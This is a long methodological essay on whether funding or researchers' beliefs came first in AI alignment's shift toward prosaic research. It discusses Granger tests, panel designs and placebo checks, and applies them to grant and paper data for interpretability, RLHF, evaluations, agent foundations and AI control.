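| 17 agendas over 10 years, two lags, with agenda and year effects | 136 | 28 | 108 | 3.08 | 5% |

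Wang (2017), in *The relationship between the number of editorial board members*, illustrates the mixed results that short series tend to produce. Wang tested whether universities with more people on the editorial boards of chemistry journals go on to publish more in those journals, or the other way round. Each university had 17 annual data points, and nine universities had data that met the test's requirements. Six of the nine showed no predictive relationship in either direction. Board members predicted articles at one university, and articles predicted board members at two. At the University of California, Los Angeles, the coefficients had the wrong sign, so more board members predicted fewer articles. Wang sensibly concluded that there was no apparent causal relationship.

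Chance could account for most of the five significant results Wang found. Nine universities, two directions and four choices of lag make 72 tests, and we would expect 3.6 of them to be significant at the 5% level if no relationship existed.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also ran Granger tests on their 12 annual points, and found that papers predicted later grants in 73–80% of topics. They give no results for the opposite direction, so grants may predict papers just as often. They describe using lags of up to 11 years, but 12 points are too few for an ordinary Granger test with more than three lags. They used the chi-squared version of the test, which is only accurate for long series. With 12 points, its usual form has a false-positive rate of about 14% with two lags and 29% with three, even if the data meet every other assumption. Those rates are well below 73%, but shared trends could account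 for much of the difference.

A study can compare many topics across two periods instead of following one topic for many years. Klavans and Boyack (2017), in *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence*, sorted the scientific literature into 91,726 topics and matched them to $203 billion of US government grants. They measured each topic's prominence in 2010 from its papers' citations and views and the standing of the journals. Prominence alone explained 37% of the variation in funding for 2011–2013. Funding for 2008–2010 alone explained 70%, and adding prominence raised this to 71%.

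Prominence loses nearly all of its predictive power once past funding is included, though on its own it seems to predict funding well. It explains only about 4% of the variation that past funding leaves unexplained. This is partly because many grants ran through both periods, which makes past funding an unusually strong predictor. An analyst of alignment should therefore try to predict new awards, excluding later payments on old ones. Klavans and Boyack also estimate that their text matching put at least a quarter of grants in the wrong topic, which would make any real link look weaker.

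### What monthly data would add

Annual data can't order events within a year, and they can make one series appear to move first when it didn't. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) cites research going back to 1981 on how infrequent sampling distorts Granger tests, sometimes producing links that don't exist.

*Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) evaluates a way to check which series moved first. If belief leads money, running both series backwards should make money appear to lead belief. In simulations with thinned-out or averaged data, tests that used this check did not produce false links. Each simulated series had 2,000 points, so the check might work with monthly alignment data but probably not with ten annual totals.

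Ten years of monthly data would provide 120 points. Two lags would cover only two months, which is too short for a funder to respond, so the analyst would want about 12. Even with 12 lags, the other series would have to remove only 21% of the error left after predicting a series from its own past for the result to be significant.

Monthly data help less than the larger number of observations suggests. Many funders award grants in rounds, which leaves most months without grants, and no survey has tracked alignment researchers' beliefs month by month. A series of 120 months also still covers only one shift to prosaic alignment, though in more detail.

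More frequent data don't remove recording delays either. Novelli, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum‐Phase Property of the Hemodynamic Response Function*, found that delayed and blurred measurements can still show reliably whether one signal helps to predict another if the original signal can be reconstructed from past and present measurements alone. Most realistic models of the brain's blood response meet this condition. This is consistent with David and colleagues, who compared the strength of the two directions, which blurring still distorts. But a fixed delay doesn't meet the condition, because undoing it would require future measurements. Publication queues and database backlogs are largely fixed delays, so the analyst has to shift the dates to correct for them before running the test.

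### A panel of agendas

A panel follows many agendas over the same years, so the analyst can compare interpretability with scalable oversight as well as 2021 with 2022. With *a* for the agenda and *t* for the year, the equation is

*B*(*a*, *t*) = *α*(*a*) + *γ*(*t*) + *ρ*₁*B*(*a*, *t* − 1) + *ρ*₂*B*(*a*, *t* − 2) + *β*₁*M*(*a*, *t* − 1) + *β*₂*M*(*a*, *t* − 2) + error

The agenda effect *α* absorbs anything constant about an agenda, such as interpretability always having more researchers than agent foundations. The year effect *γ* absorbs anything that moves all agendas equally in one year, including the growth of the field. If *β*₁ or *β*₂ is clearly above zero, agendas that gained more money than others later gained more support. The analyst then swaps *B* and *M* to test whether agendas that gained more support later gained more money.

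Year effects remove a common cause only if it affects every agenda equally, but GPT-3 made work on language models more attractive and probably made agent foundations less so. A panel could therefore still show funding leading belief only because funders reacted to GPT-3 faster than researchers did. The analyst could add a separate effect for how closely each agenda depends on language models, but that would also absorb much of the shift toward language models itself.

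The 136 observations in the table also contain less information than their number suggests. One large grant can pay for work on several agendas, and one unusual event can affect an agenda for years, so the amount of information is closer to 17 independent observations than to 136. Standard errors should allow for this. With only eight usable years, the equation also tends to underestimate how strongly an agenda's own past predicts its future, and the estimated effect of funding can include some of the difference.

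*Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2020) used a related design that is easier to interpret. It matched each of 11,539 topics on which scientists had won prizes with five topics in the same discipline that had no prize. The matched topics' growth had been statistically indistinguishable from the prizewinning topic's in each of the previous ten years, on six measures including papers, citations and new entrants. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had about 40% more papers and 37% more new entrants than their matches, and had kept more of their existing researchers. In a subsample of 2,853 topics, NIH funding was the same before and after the prize.

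A topic can grow after a rise in status without any rise in grants from its main public funder. Jin and colleagues don't claim that the prizes caused the growth, and a prize committee may have chosen topics that were about to grow anyway. They also checked the matched topics for unusual growth from the year of the prize and found none.

An alignment version could treat Open Philanthropy's 2021 call as the event and compare agendas it named with similar ones it didn't. If the call changed what people worked on, the two groups should have grown in parallel before October 2021 and diverged afterwards. Good matches would be hard to find because alignment has only dozens of agendas, many with too few papers before 2022 to compare, whereas Jin and colleagues could choose from thousands of topics.

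### An analysis plan

The analyst should save a dated copy of every database before starting, because the records keep changing. Gracia reran an unchanged program after PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, revised 1.3 million of its 40 million records. The program picked the same twenty topics but put eight in a different order. The analyst should also deposit the plan with someone else before looking at the results. Gracia wrote the rules for the study of funders in advance, but didn't have anyone else timestamp them.

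The plan should use a range for each recording delay. In the example at the start of this section, the observed lag was −5 months. Suppose the analyst knows only that papers appear 8 to 20 months after a change of belief, and that grants appear in the database 1 to 6 months after a commitment. The true lag is the observed lag minus the grant delay plus the paper delay, so it lies between −5 − 6 + 8 = −3 months and −5 − 1 + 20 = 14 months. Money could have come anywhere from three months before the change in belief to 14 months after it. If project records showed that papers always take at least 12 months, the range would narrow to between 1 and 14 months, and belief would have come first.

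The plan should also name one classification of papers and grants as the main version. The analyst then repeats the calculation with alternatives, such as defining prosaic work by method, excluding grants for training programmes, or excluding Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

Placebo dates test whether the method finds leads where there are none. The analyst assigns the turn a false date, such as 2016 or 2017, and repeats the analysis using only data from before the real turn. If money appears to lead by as much as it does around 2021, the 2021 result reflects the method or a long-run trend. Alignment's history is too short for many placebo dates, so the analyst should also pair alignment funding with papers on unrelated subjects, such as computer graphics. With 19 unrelated subjects, the real pair has a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest lead by luck.

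Each placebo run should repeat the search as well as the final calculation, so if the analyst tried 21 lags and four classifications and kept the strongest result, every placebo run should do the same. Gracia tested the detector this way, randomly reassigning topics' outcomes 20,000 times and keeping the best-scoring method each time. No run had more than 47 successes in 120 places, while the detector had 85. For alignment, the analyst shouldn't create placebos by shuffling the years of a series, because that destroys the dependence between neighbouring years. Xie and Zhu showed that shuffling tests also find a relationship between nearly every pair of long, unrelated random walks.

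The last part of the plan is a rule for when to claim that one series moved first. In Gracia's study, for example, Gracia would claim that the detector came before a funder only if the funder first named at least ten of the detector's successful topics after the detector had identified them. Four funders met this threshold at first. Gracia then checked for older names for the topics and found, for instance, that the Wellcome Trust had funded research on *Clostridium difficile* before the bacterium was renamed. This left no funder with more than seven cases, so Gracia claimed no lead over any of them, despite having a financial interest in the company that sells the detector's lists.

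For alignment, the analyst could report that belief or money moved first only if all of these hold:

- In the main version, the range of true lags is entirely above or entirely below zero for every combination of plausible delays.
- No alternative classification gives a range entirely on the other side of zero.
- The lead is larger than in at least 95% of the placebo runs.
- Leaving out any one agenda, or any one large grant, doesn't reverse the order.

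If the range of possible lags includes zero, the analyst should report "order undetermined" and give the range, such as "funding changed between 3 months before beliefs and 14 months after". This doesn't mean that the two changed together. To claim that, the analyst would need a narrow range around zero, perhaps three months on either side, which isn't possible when delays are known only to within a year.

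## What the existing data show about the order of events

The existing data fall well short of that standard because nobody has measured the recording delays for alignment research, and no series tracks researchers' beliefs through the turn. But yearly paper counts and grant records are good enough to test several claims about money and research. Some of those claims depend on how a grant was labelled.

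### The field as a whole

The paper counts below come from the 2026 history dataset, whose compiler ran one arXiv query for safety research in general and one for each agenda. The grant figures come from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*.

| Year | All safety papers | Interpretability papers | RLHF papers | Open Philanthropy's technical grants, without evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
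| 2020 | — | 34 | — | — |
| 2021 | 351 | 69 | 25 | — |
| 2022 | 427 | 81 | 43 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | 890 | 125 | 275 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 257 | 1,010 | $10.8 million, projected |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 657 | 1,777 | — |

From 2022 to 2024, the number of safety papers rose fivefold while these grants fell by 83%, or perhaps by half after allowing for late database entries. The research may still have depended on the money. If grants lead to their main papers six months to three years later, the papers of 2024 came from grants that began between 2021 and mid-2024, a period that includes the funder's peak.

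Funding per paper is better evidence. Open Philanthropy's grants, excluding those for evaluations, came to $145,000 per safety paper in 2022 and $4,900 in 2024. Even if all the 2022 money had gone to the 2024 papers, it would have come to $28,000 per paper, enough to pay a researcher for a few months, so someone else must have paid for most of the 2024 papers. The conference tracker's search for affiliations and acknowledgments supports the same conclusion.

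Total funding probably didn't fall either. The history dataset has about $242 million in itemised grants from all funders for 2022 and 2023, and about $335 million since the start of 2024, with nothing yet recorded for 2026. Multi-year government budgets inflate the later figure. Still, an analyst who uses only one funder's database will see funding fall as the number of papers rises, even though the recorded total across all funders also rises.

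Safety papers on arXiv increased by 22% in 2022, 108% in 2023, 146% in 2024 and 74% in 2025. Growth accelerated in the first full year after ChatGPT's release, one or two years after Open Philanthropy's technical grants peaked. Either a common cause or a delayed effect of the grants would produce that order. The acceleration looks less sharp under ETO's wider definition of safety. ETO's count grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, an average of 33% a year, while the arXiv count grew by an average of 59% a year from 2021 to 2023.

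### Interpretability and the 37-fold claim

The best evidence that research started before grants comes from interpretability. The number of papers doubled between 2020 and 2021, too large a rise to be due to chance. Open Philanthropy didn't publish its call for deep learning projects until 28 October 2021. By then, most of that year's papers were probably already public, after months of work. The early counts are probably too low, because the query relies partly on terms such as "sparse autoencoders" that became common later.

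Growth then nearly stopped. The increase from 69 papers to 81 in 2022 could easily be chance, and a much larger rise followed. Awards made in April 2022 would have led to their main papers between October 2022 and April 2025, so they could have contributed to that second rise, as could ChatGPT.

The history dataset's compiler makes a stronger claim, that attention to interpretability ran about 37 times ahead of its money. The figure comes from this formula:

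factor = papers on the agenda / (average papers per dollar across agendas × grants to the agenda)

The formula contains no dates, although "ran ahead" suggests an order in time. The factor would be the same whether every interpretability grant had arrived in 2015 or 2025. It measures how many papers an agenda has relative to its funding, and it depends almost entirely on the $1.04 million that the dataset lists for interpretability.

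That total is far too low, since Open Philanthropy's grant to EleutherAI alone was $2.64 million over four years. Open Philanthropy gave David Bau's group at Northeastern University $1.10 million in 2024, and its *Northeastern University* records a further $116,072 for the university in September 2023. It also gave Harvard $1 million for work on interpretability, controllability and safety, including whether language models form internal models of their users. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* lists $737,000 for Atticus Geiger's group in September 2024. Open Philanthropy also made two small grants, to Neel Nanda ($70,000) and FAR.AI ($50,000).

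Those seven grants total $5.7 million, and there are others, such as an earlier one to Northeastern in November 2022. The table shows how the factor changes as the funding figures are corrected. The last row adds the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire and, for a fair comparison, includes the other safety companies' equity in the average.

| What counts as interpretability money | Amount | Papers relative to money |
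|---|---|---|
| The dataset's itemised grants | $1.04 million | 37 times the average |
| The seven Open Philanthropy grants | $5.7 million | About 7 times |
| Those grants and Goodfire's equity | $55.7 million | About average |

The funding figures still leave out company research teams. At $600,000 a person per year, the figure used earlier for OpenAI and Anthropic, $38 million would pay about 13 people for five years. Adding that amount would close the gap even without Goodfire's money. A full correction would also have to include company spending on other agendas, so nobody can calculate the true factor, but it is unlikely to be close to 37.

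The missing salaries also affect the dates. Chris Olah and colleagues began publishing their "Circuits" articles, which launched much of interpretability research, in March 2020, while Olah worked at OpenAI. The research came before most of the philanthropic grants for it, but OpenAI was already funding it through salaries.

### RLHF and evaluations

The dataset has no itemised grants for RLHF, the training method based on human feedback. The method's founding paper came out in 2017, the year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, but its co-author Paul Christiano was already at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy was considering that grant.

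The number of RLHF papers rose more than sixfold in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Philanthropy can't explain that rise, but commercial demand and new evidence both can. ChatGPT was the most convincing demonstration yet that RLHF worked, and it also gave companies the best reason to pay people to improve the method. Because so much of this research is commercial, the rise is weak evidence about why alignment researchers changed direction.

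The dataset has no itemised money for evaluations before 2024 and then $96.7 million, nearly all of it from 2024 and 2025. Government budgets in Canada, Australia, the US and the EU make up about $76 million of this. The compiler filed the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models, under field-building. Counting its $159 million under evaluations instead would date the first large sums to 2023.

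The dataset also records only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations. *Brief analysis* estimates that 68% of the funder's $28 million in technical grants for 2024, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, mostly through the call for benchmarks.

Some evaluation work came before any of this funding. Beth Barnes started ARC Evals in 2022 inside the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's nonprofit, and her team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. But the center already had general support from Open Philanthropy, and that money isn't listed under evaluations.

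Papers on evaluations are harder to date because the sources differ on how many there are. The dataset places evaluations close to the average ratio of papers to money, which, taken literally, implies about two and a half times as many papers on evaluations as on interpretability. The conference tracker has 657 papers on interpretability and 55 on dangerous-capability evaluations, almost none of the latter from before 2023. The arXiv query probably catches many ordinary benchmarks, and the tracker puts some related work under red-teaming. By the tracker's figures, a few groups started work before the large sums arrived, and most conference papers came after the money. Evaluations are therefore the most plausible case of money drawing researchers to an agenda, though governments and funders were also reacting to more capable models.

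### Agent foundations

Most accounts of the turn say that agent foundations declined, but the decline is hard to date because arXiv searches and conference papers miss too much of the work to show a trend. The dataset lists agent foundations among the agendas where funding outpaced papers, but an incomplete count of papers would produce the same result.

Grants don't give an early date either. The dataset's compiler writes that abstract theory stopped convincing donors around 2020 and 2021. But Open Philanthropy's advisers were already unconvinced in 2016, and Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI a larger grant the next year and was supporting it in 2020.

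No yearly count of people working on agent foundations exists, but there is some evidence of where MIRI thought people should work. MIRI's *October 2021 Newsletter* (2021) expressed excitement about Redwood Research, a new nonprofit working on existing kinds of models, and encouraged MIRI's supporters to consider applying for jobs there. Buck Shlegeris, a Redwood co-founder, had worked on MIRI's 2017 project. So MIRI was encouraging people to consider jobs at a prosaic lab more than two years before it announced that research was no longer its priority.

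These dates suggest that confidence and recruitment weakened before the main funder withdrew. They don't show that agent foundations shrank in absolute terms before 2024, because its share of the field would have fallen anyway as newcomers joined other agendas.

### Redwood's grants and AI control

AI control is the clearest case in which funding seems to come first. The dataset lists control grants from 2021, well before papers on it appear. Nearly all of that early money went to Redwood, which presented control as a research agenda in 2023. The compiler labeled the earlier grants as control because Redwood later became known for it.

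In its grant records, Open Philanthropy instead describes the $9.42 million it gave Redwood in four grants in 2021 as general support for a new institution working on alignment. It added $10.7 million over 18 months in August 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023, both also for general support. None of the three descriptions mentions control. The dataset also counts $6.6 million that the FTX Future Fund promised in July 2022 but Redwood never received.

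Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that Redwood first used the money to try to build a classifier that would reliably stop a language model from continuing a story with an injury. *Redwood Research’s current project*, a 2021 post, describes the work then under way as applied alignment. In late 2021 Redwood split its staff between that project and interpretability. By December 2022 Shlegeris had serious doubts about interpretability, and in the first half of 2023 the team looked for problems where access to a model's internals would work better than simpler methods.

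Control came out of a meeting with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who suggested spending the last 20 minutes on what Redwood would do if it had to align AI systems immediately. Greenblatt spent two weeks on the question, then about two months. He and Shlegeris noticed that most of the promising answers involved preventing or detecting harmful actions by an AI that might be working against its developers. The resulting paper took about four months and came out in late 2023.

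Neither Redwood nor its funder had the control agenda in 2021. Dating control funding to that year and control research to that paper would therefore make it look as if funding came first by two years or more.

Spreading the grants over time shows the size of the error. Suppose the 18-month grant began in August 2022 and control work began in July 2023. Control work could then have received at most $9.5 million of the $25.4 million that Open Philanthropy gave, made up of about $4.2 million from the last seven months of that grant and all $5.3 million from 2023. Even this estimate is generous, because Redwood also worked on other subjects and ran a large shared office.

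The same labelling mistake that wrongly makes funding appear to have come first in control also makes interpretability look less well funded than it was. If $5 million of Redwood's grants paid for interpretability in 2021 and 2022, adding it to the seven Open Philanthropy grants brings the total to $10.7 million, and the factor of 7 drops to less than 4.

Analysts should label each grant by the purpose stated when it was awarded, and put general support in a separate category. If they also want to know what the money paid for, they can divide it among the recipient's projects month by month. Award dates for Redwood's grants can be misleading because a single entry can combine several decisions. Good Ventures lists two grants to Redwood totalling $8.79 million, while Open Philanthropy's page lists four totalling $9.42 million.

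Set side by side, the agendas don't share one order:

| Agenda | Output | Recorded money | Apparent order | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Doubled in 2021; 657 papers in 2025 | Known dedicated grants mostly from November 2022 | Output first | Company salaries and general support are missing |
| RLHF | 43 papers in 2022, 275 in 2023 | No itemised grants | Output without grants | Companies paid for much of the work |
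| Evaluations | ARC Evals from 2022; conference papers mostly later | $96.7 million, nearly all in 2024 and 2025 | A little work, then money, then more work | Misfiled grants; no reliable yearly count |
| Agent foundations | 27 conference papers from 2019 to 2026 | Grants to MIRI from 2016 | Money first | Most of the output is missing |
| AI control | First major paper in late 2023 | Grants to Redwood from 2021 | Money first | The grants were for general support |

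### Where belief fits

All of these comparisons are between funding and papers. To compare funding with beliefs, an analyst needs dated statements of what people believed, and very few people made such statements at the right time.

Christiano is the best example. He made the case for prosaic alignment in November 2016, four months before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and more than three years before GPT-3. He later wrote in *AMA*, a question session that opened on 30 April 2021, that he had left OpenAI largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* reproduces a grant record showing that Open Philanthropy supported his new nonprofit in March 2022 and gave it another $1.25 million that November. He had announced his direction about 11 months before the first of those grants, although someone with his reputation and contacts could reasonably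 have expected support.

MIRI's leaders lost confidence in their 2017 project while they were well funded. Redwood's case is similar. Its researchers had developed a way to score explanations of what happens inside a model, and published explanations got unimpressive scores. Greenblatt also tried to work out how small models choose between "is" and "was", and found many small rules with no simple summary. The researchers' doubts about interpretability grew a few months after an unrestricted grant of $10.7 million, while the field was becoming more popular elsewhere. No funder had asked them to stop working on it.

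These accounts are good evidence that results can change researchers' minds, though Shlegeris and Greenblatt were recalling events from years earlier. The accounts are weaker evidence about why the field turned to prosaic work, because most of these people were leaving an agenda or moving against the trend. Only Christiano's 2016 post shows someone favouring prosaic alignment before the large grants for it.

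Statements made at the time are also not fully reliable. Shlegeris says that Redwood felt pressure to project strength because it was competing with Anthropic for staff, and that its first paper initially made the results sound better than they were. Redwood published a more cautious account after criticism. A researcher coding the first version for beliefs would have recorded more confidence in the method than the results justified.

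For everyone else, it is unknown whether beliefs or funding changed first. In October 2021, Redwood's staff guessed that about 100 people worked on alignment because of catastrophic risk, with roughly 30 each in nonprofits, company labs and universities, and 10 working independently. Dated statements exist for perhaps a tenth of them, and no survey asked the field comparable questions before and after the shift.

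### What supporters of each explanation can claim

Some of the data support the view that evidence drove the turn. The number of interpretability papers doubled before Open Philanthropy could have paid for them through its 2021 call, Redwood and MIRI changed direction without a funder requiring it, and specialist grants were too small to pay for most of the later boom. The 37-fold figure can't be used to support this view, and a shortage of recorded grants doesn't prove that nobody was paying.

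People who favour the incentives explanation can no longer cite AI control as a case where funding came first. They can still argue that company salaries supported prosaic research early but are missing from every data series, and that work on RLHF and evaluations grew fastest once companies, governments or funders wanted it.

Their best remaining argument is that grants could have made the field more prosaic by affecting who worked in it, without changing any established researcher's mind. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood millions of dollars when it had almost no track record, and Redwood was already committed to prosaic alignment. In December 2021, Redwood brought about 40 people to Berkeley for three weeks of machine learning training. Shlegeris estimates that about 70% of the motivation for the program was to help people already interested in AI safety get jobs in it and do them better,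 and he thinks perhaps most participants now work in the field.

Safety papers doubled in 2023 and RLHF papers rose sixfold, just after ChatGPT gave researchers, companies and governments the same new information. That common cause fits the timing of the boom at least as well as the explanation that beliefs changed first or the explanation that funding did.

Supporters of the feedback explanation can cite the origin of AI control as evidence. A grantmaker asked a question, two researchers whom her employer already funded spent months answering it, and their answer became a research agenda. The grant database doesn't record that conversation, and yearly totals can't show the order of events because the conversation, the research and the next grant all fall in 2023.

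## What an order of events can and cannot establish

Even if better data settled the dates, the order of events would not establish whether evidence or incentives drove the change. Belief in interpretability could rise a year before the money for it without evidence being the cause, and the money could rise first without incentives being the cause.

Economists once had a similar argument about the money supply. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had found that changes in the US money supply tended to come before changes in national income. At a conference on Nantucket in 1969, the economist James Tobin called such timing "no evidence about causation whatsoever". He had built one model in which money drove the business cycle and another in which it had no effect on anything. The second produced leads and lags that looked more like money causing income than the first did. By Tobin's account,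 Friedman replied that he knew better than to infer causes from timing. The two continued the dispute in print in May 1970, an exchange that *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc* (Hammond, 2009) calls Friedman's most famous encounter over the question.

An alignment funder could easily produce a misleading lead of this kind. Suppose an agenda has 10 supporters in its first year, then 20, 50, 80, 90 and 90 over the next five years, and a funder gives $1 million each year for every ten new supporters. Grants peak in the third and fourth years and support peaks in the fifth, so funding seems to have changed first, although the funder was only reacting to growth in support.

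Still, Tobin's claim seems too strong. His model in which money has no effect matched Friedman and Schwartz's findings closely, while Friedman's theory matched them badly. The timing was therefore evidence against Friedman's theory. An analyst can learn from an order of events whenever one explanation makes that order more likely than another does, but it is difficult to work out how likely each explanation makes it.

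### New models

GPT-3 could have changed the minds of funders and researchers separately. In their 2016 review of MIRI's work, Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that agent foundations would help if deep learning succeeded soon. Any funder or researcher who still held that view in 2020 had a reason to think less of agent foundations after seeing GPT-3. If the funder changed course first, it may have reacted faster to GPT-3 without influencing the researchers.

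When a new model comes out, a change in belief that precedes funding does not establish that evidence drove the change. GPT-3 provided new evidence about language models, but it also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hire, so a researcher who switched to language models before any grant arrived might have been thinking about those jobs.

More precise dates help only a little, because both groups would move after the release anyway. It would help more to have conditional forecasts from before the release, in which people said what they would work on if deep learning kept improving, and what they would work on if nobody paid for it. The 2016 review comes close to this for one funder's advisers, but no comparable record exists for the researchers who changed direction.

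### Money that researchers expect

Open Philanthropy opened its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* in October 2021. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years, and the final deadline was 17 January 2022. Someone who switched to interpretability in November 2021 did so five months before the awards, but may still have switched because of the prospect of an award.

Researchers may change their questions to suit a funder even without a call for proposals. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It argues that once tobacco companies had made clear which questions they wouldn't fund, it would have made sense for researchers to change their questions to improve their chances. This inference is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure whether researchers did so.

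Better evidence comes from a Swedish study of grant calls in which a foundation had chosen the topic. The study is Mancuso and Broström's *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2026), and an earlier version, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), gives the details. The foundation received 1,234 applications to 21 calls and funded 152 of them. Mancuso and Broström measured how closely each scientist's papers resembled the text of the call, from five years before it to five years after. Rejected applicants moved towards the call by 11.6% of a standard deviation more than similar scientists who hadn't applied, and winners moved no further than rejected applicants.

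Mancuso and Broström think that writing a proposal gave people new ideas and contacts, and that rejected applicants found money elsewhere. Some applicants may also have already been moving towards the topic. The groups' topics had moved in parallel before the calls, which is evidence against this, but Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have ruled it out.

If Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals changed the research direction of everyone who applied, comparing winners with rejected applicants would show no effect. An analyst therefore also needs a third group of similar alignment researchers who never applied. Open Philanthropy has published the winners' names, but only it can supply the names of the applicants it rejected.

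Private forecasts would also help. If a researcher wrote in the summer of 2021 that she had almost no chance of funding for interpretability, and switched to it anyway, anticipated funding is a poor explanation for the switch. The forecast should also cover her old topic, because even a small chance of funding for interpretability could be better than her prospects there. For example, a 10% chance of $1 million is worth $100,000 on average.

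### Researchers who advise funders

Chris Olah wrote the interpretability section of the 2021 call, according to *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021). He had been publishing on the subject since before the call existed, so his belief came before the money, but the order was reversed for any applicant who read his section and changed topic to suit it.

Open Philanthropy had been taking researchers' advice for years. *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) summarizes a conversation that Open Philanthropy held while investigating the risks of AI. In September 2016, MIRI (2016) noted that Open Philanthropy had expressed interest in supporting work related to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Four of that paper's authors were technical advisers to the funder. Open Philanthropy again consulted its advisers when it drew up the list of research areas for its 2025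 call.

Grant records partly reflect what a few researchers believed. Suppose a researcher comes to believe in a research agenda in January and tells a grantmaker in March. The grantmaker opens a call for proposals in June, and the researcher publishes her reasons in September. In the public record, the funding appears three months before her belief, although her belief caused the funding.

Early belief among advisers does not prove that evidence drove the change. All four 2016 advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured alignment work based on it. The interpretability section of the 2021 call mostly invited work similar to Olah's. People sincerely recommend the research they know best, so their advice may reflect their training as much as any new result.

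Dated records of the advice would settle some of these cases. Open Philanthropy has published more of them than most funders, including reviews of MIRI's papers, but it removed the reviewers' names. As a result, an analyst can tell roughly when the funder received the advice but can't match it to a person's later work. A funder could solve this by letting an outside researcher read its correspondence and publish only coded dates.

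### Feedback

Christiano's comments on the 2021 call, *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, show that both evidence and other people's opinions influenced him. He wrote that he was significantly more optimistic about interpretability than he had been four years earlier. He was most excited by a result from an image model. Switching off neurons that seemed to detect curves had reduced the model's accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with a hand-written algorithm had recovered half of the loss. He warned that the sample was small enough for this to be noise.

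He then recommended the problem to newcomers. A few years earlier, he would have worried more that nobody would appreciate such work, but interest in alignment was growing and people now agreed that interpretability was central. Experiments had made him more hopeful about the research, but he was readier to recommend it because it had become popular. Anyone who took his advice and got a grant would have made it more popular still.

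Feedback can also work against researchers. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, a small interview study of biomedical researchers in Copenhagen, describes both positive and negative funding loops. Researchers who lose a grant may produce fewer results, which gives the next funder a reason to doubt their agenda.

If beliefs and funding keep affecting each other, it makes little sense to ask which changed first over the whole period. The analyst can instead estimate each effect separately, using changes in one that the other didn't cause. For example, they can measure how funding changed after a surprising experimental result shifted beliefs, and how beliefs changed after a funder went bankrupt.

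### Beliefs that people state but don't hold

The interpretability section of the 2021 call was for methods with a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding of neural networks. An applicant who doubted that anyone would ever achieve this had good reason not to say so. Christiano, who was commenting rather than applying, openly questioned the call's treatment of neurons that respond to several unrelated things as a problem to avoid.

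People who doubt an idea but publish enthusiastic posts about it to win grants will appear to have believed in it before they were funded, even if they never did. Others may hide an unfashionable belief until a grant makes it respectable, so they will appear to have adopted it after the funding arrived.

Private messages from the time are the best check, because the people writing them had less reason to please a funder. An anonymous survey can also help, and a list experiment hides individual answers even from the surveyor. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "I doubt that my main agenda will help prevent a catastrophe". Everyone reports only how many they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the extra statement. The method needs large samples. With 150 respondents in total and a standard deviation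 of one statement in each half, the 95% margin of error would be about 32 percentage points, so the true share could be zero.

### What order can rule out

A cause can't come after its effect, so an analyst can use dates to refute the claim that a grant caused a change, but only if the latest possible date for the change falls before the earliest date on which the researcher could have expected the grant. For example, Open Philanthropy's awards of April 2022 didn't fund the interpretability papers of 2021, and the public call can't have inspired papers published before it opened.

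The earliest date the call could have influenced someone depends on when that person learned of it. An outsider could have learned of it on 28 October 2021, but Olah knew about it earlier because he helped write it. Ruling out one grant as an influence also doesn't rule out other incentives, including salaries, earlier grants and the hope of a job at an AI company.

### Working out the odds

For broader claims, the order of events can only make one explanation more or less likely. The calculation is

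odds after = odds before × *P*(order | evidence) / *P*(order | incentives)

where each *P* is the probability of seeing that order if the explanation is true. Take some invented numbers. Suppose belief would come first 70% of the time if evidence drove the turn, and 40% of the time if incentives did. The first figure is below 100% because funders may respond to evidence faster than researchers. The second is well above zero because researchers may anticipate grants or advise the people who make them. An analyst who starts with even odds and finds that belief came first should then put the evidence explanation at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or 64%.

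Misreading the order a quarter of the time weakens the result. Belief now appears to come first with probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60 under the evidence explanation, and 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45 under the incentive explanation. The probability of the evidence explanation falls to 57%, only slightly above the initial 50%.

The next table also shows what happens if anticipation is more or less common than the analyst first assumed.

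| Situation | Belief appears first if evidence drove the turn | Belief appears first if incentives did | Probability of the evidence explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order read correctly | 0.70 | 0.40 | 64% |
| Order misread a quarter of the time | 0.60 | 0.45 | 57% |
| Order read correctly, but researchers often anticipate grants | 0.70 | 0.60 | 54% |
| Order read correctly, and private forecasts show that few expected grants | 0.70 | 0.10 | 88% |

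Private forecasts would help more here than perfect dates. If incentives were responsible for a change in belief, that change would be less likely to appear before the funding in private forecasts than in public statements.

Because papers take longer to appear than grant records, an analyst will probably mistake belief-first orders for money-first ones more often than the reverse. Suppose the analyst misreads 40% of belief-first orders and only 5% of money-first orders. If belief appears first despite this bias, the probability of the evidence explanation rises to 62%. If money appears first, it falls only to 44%, compared with 33% if the order were certain. On these assumptions, an apparent lead for belief is stronger evidence than an apparent lead for money.

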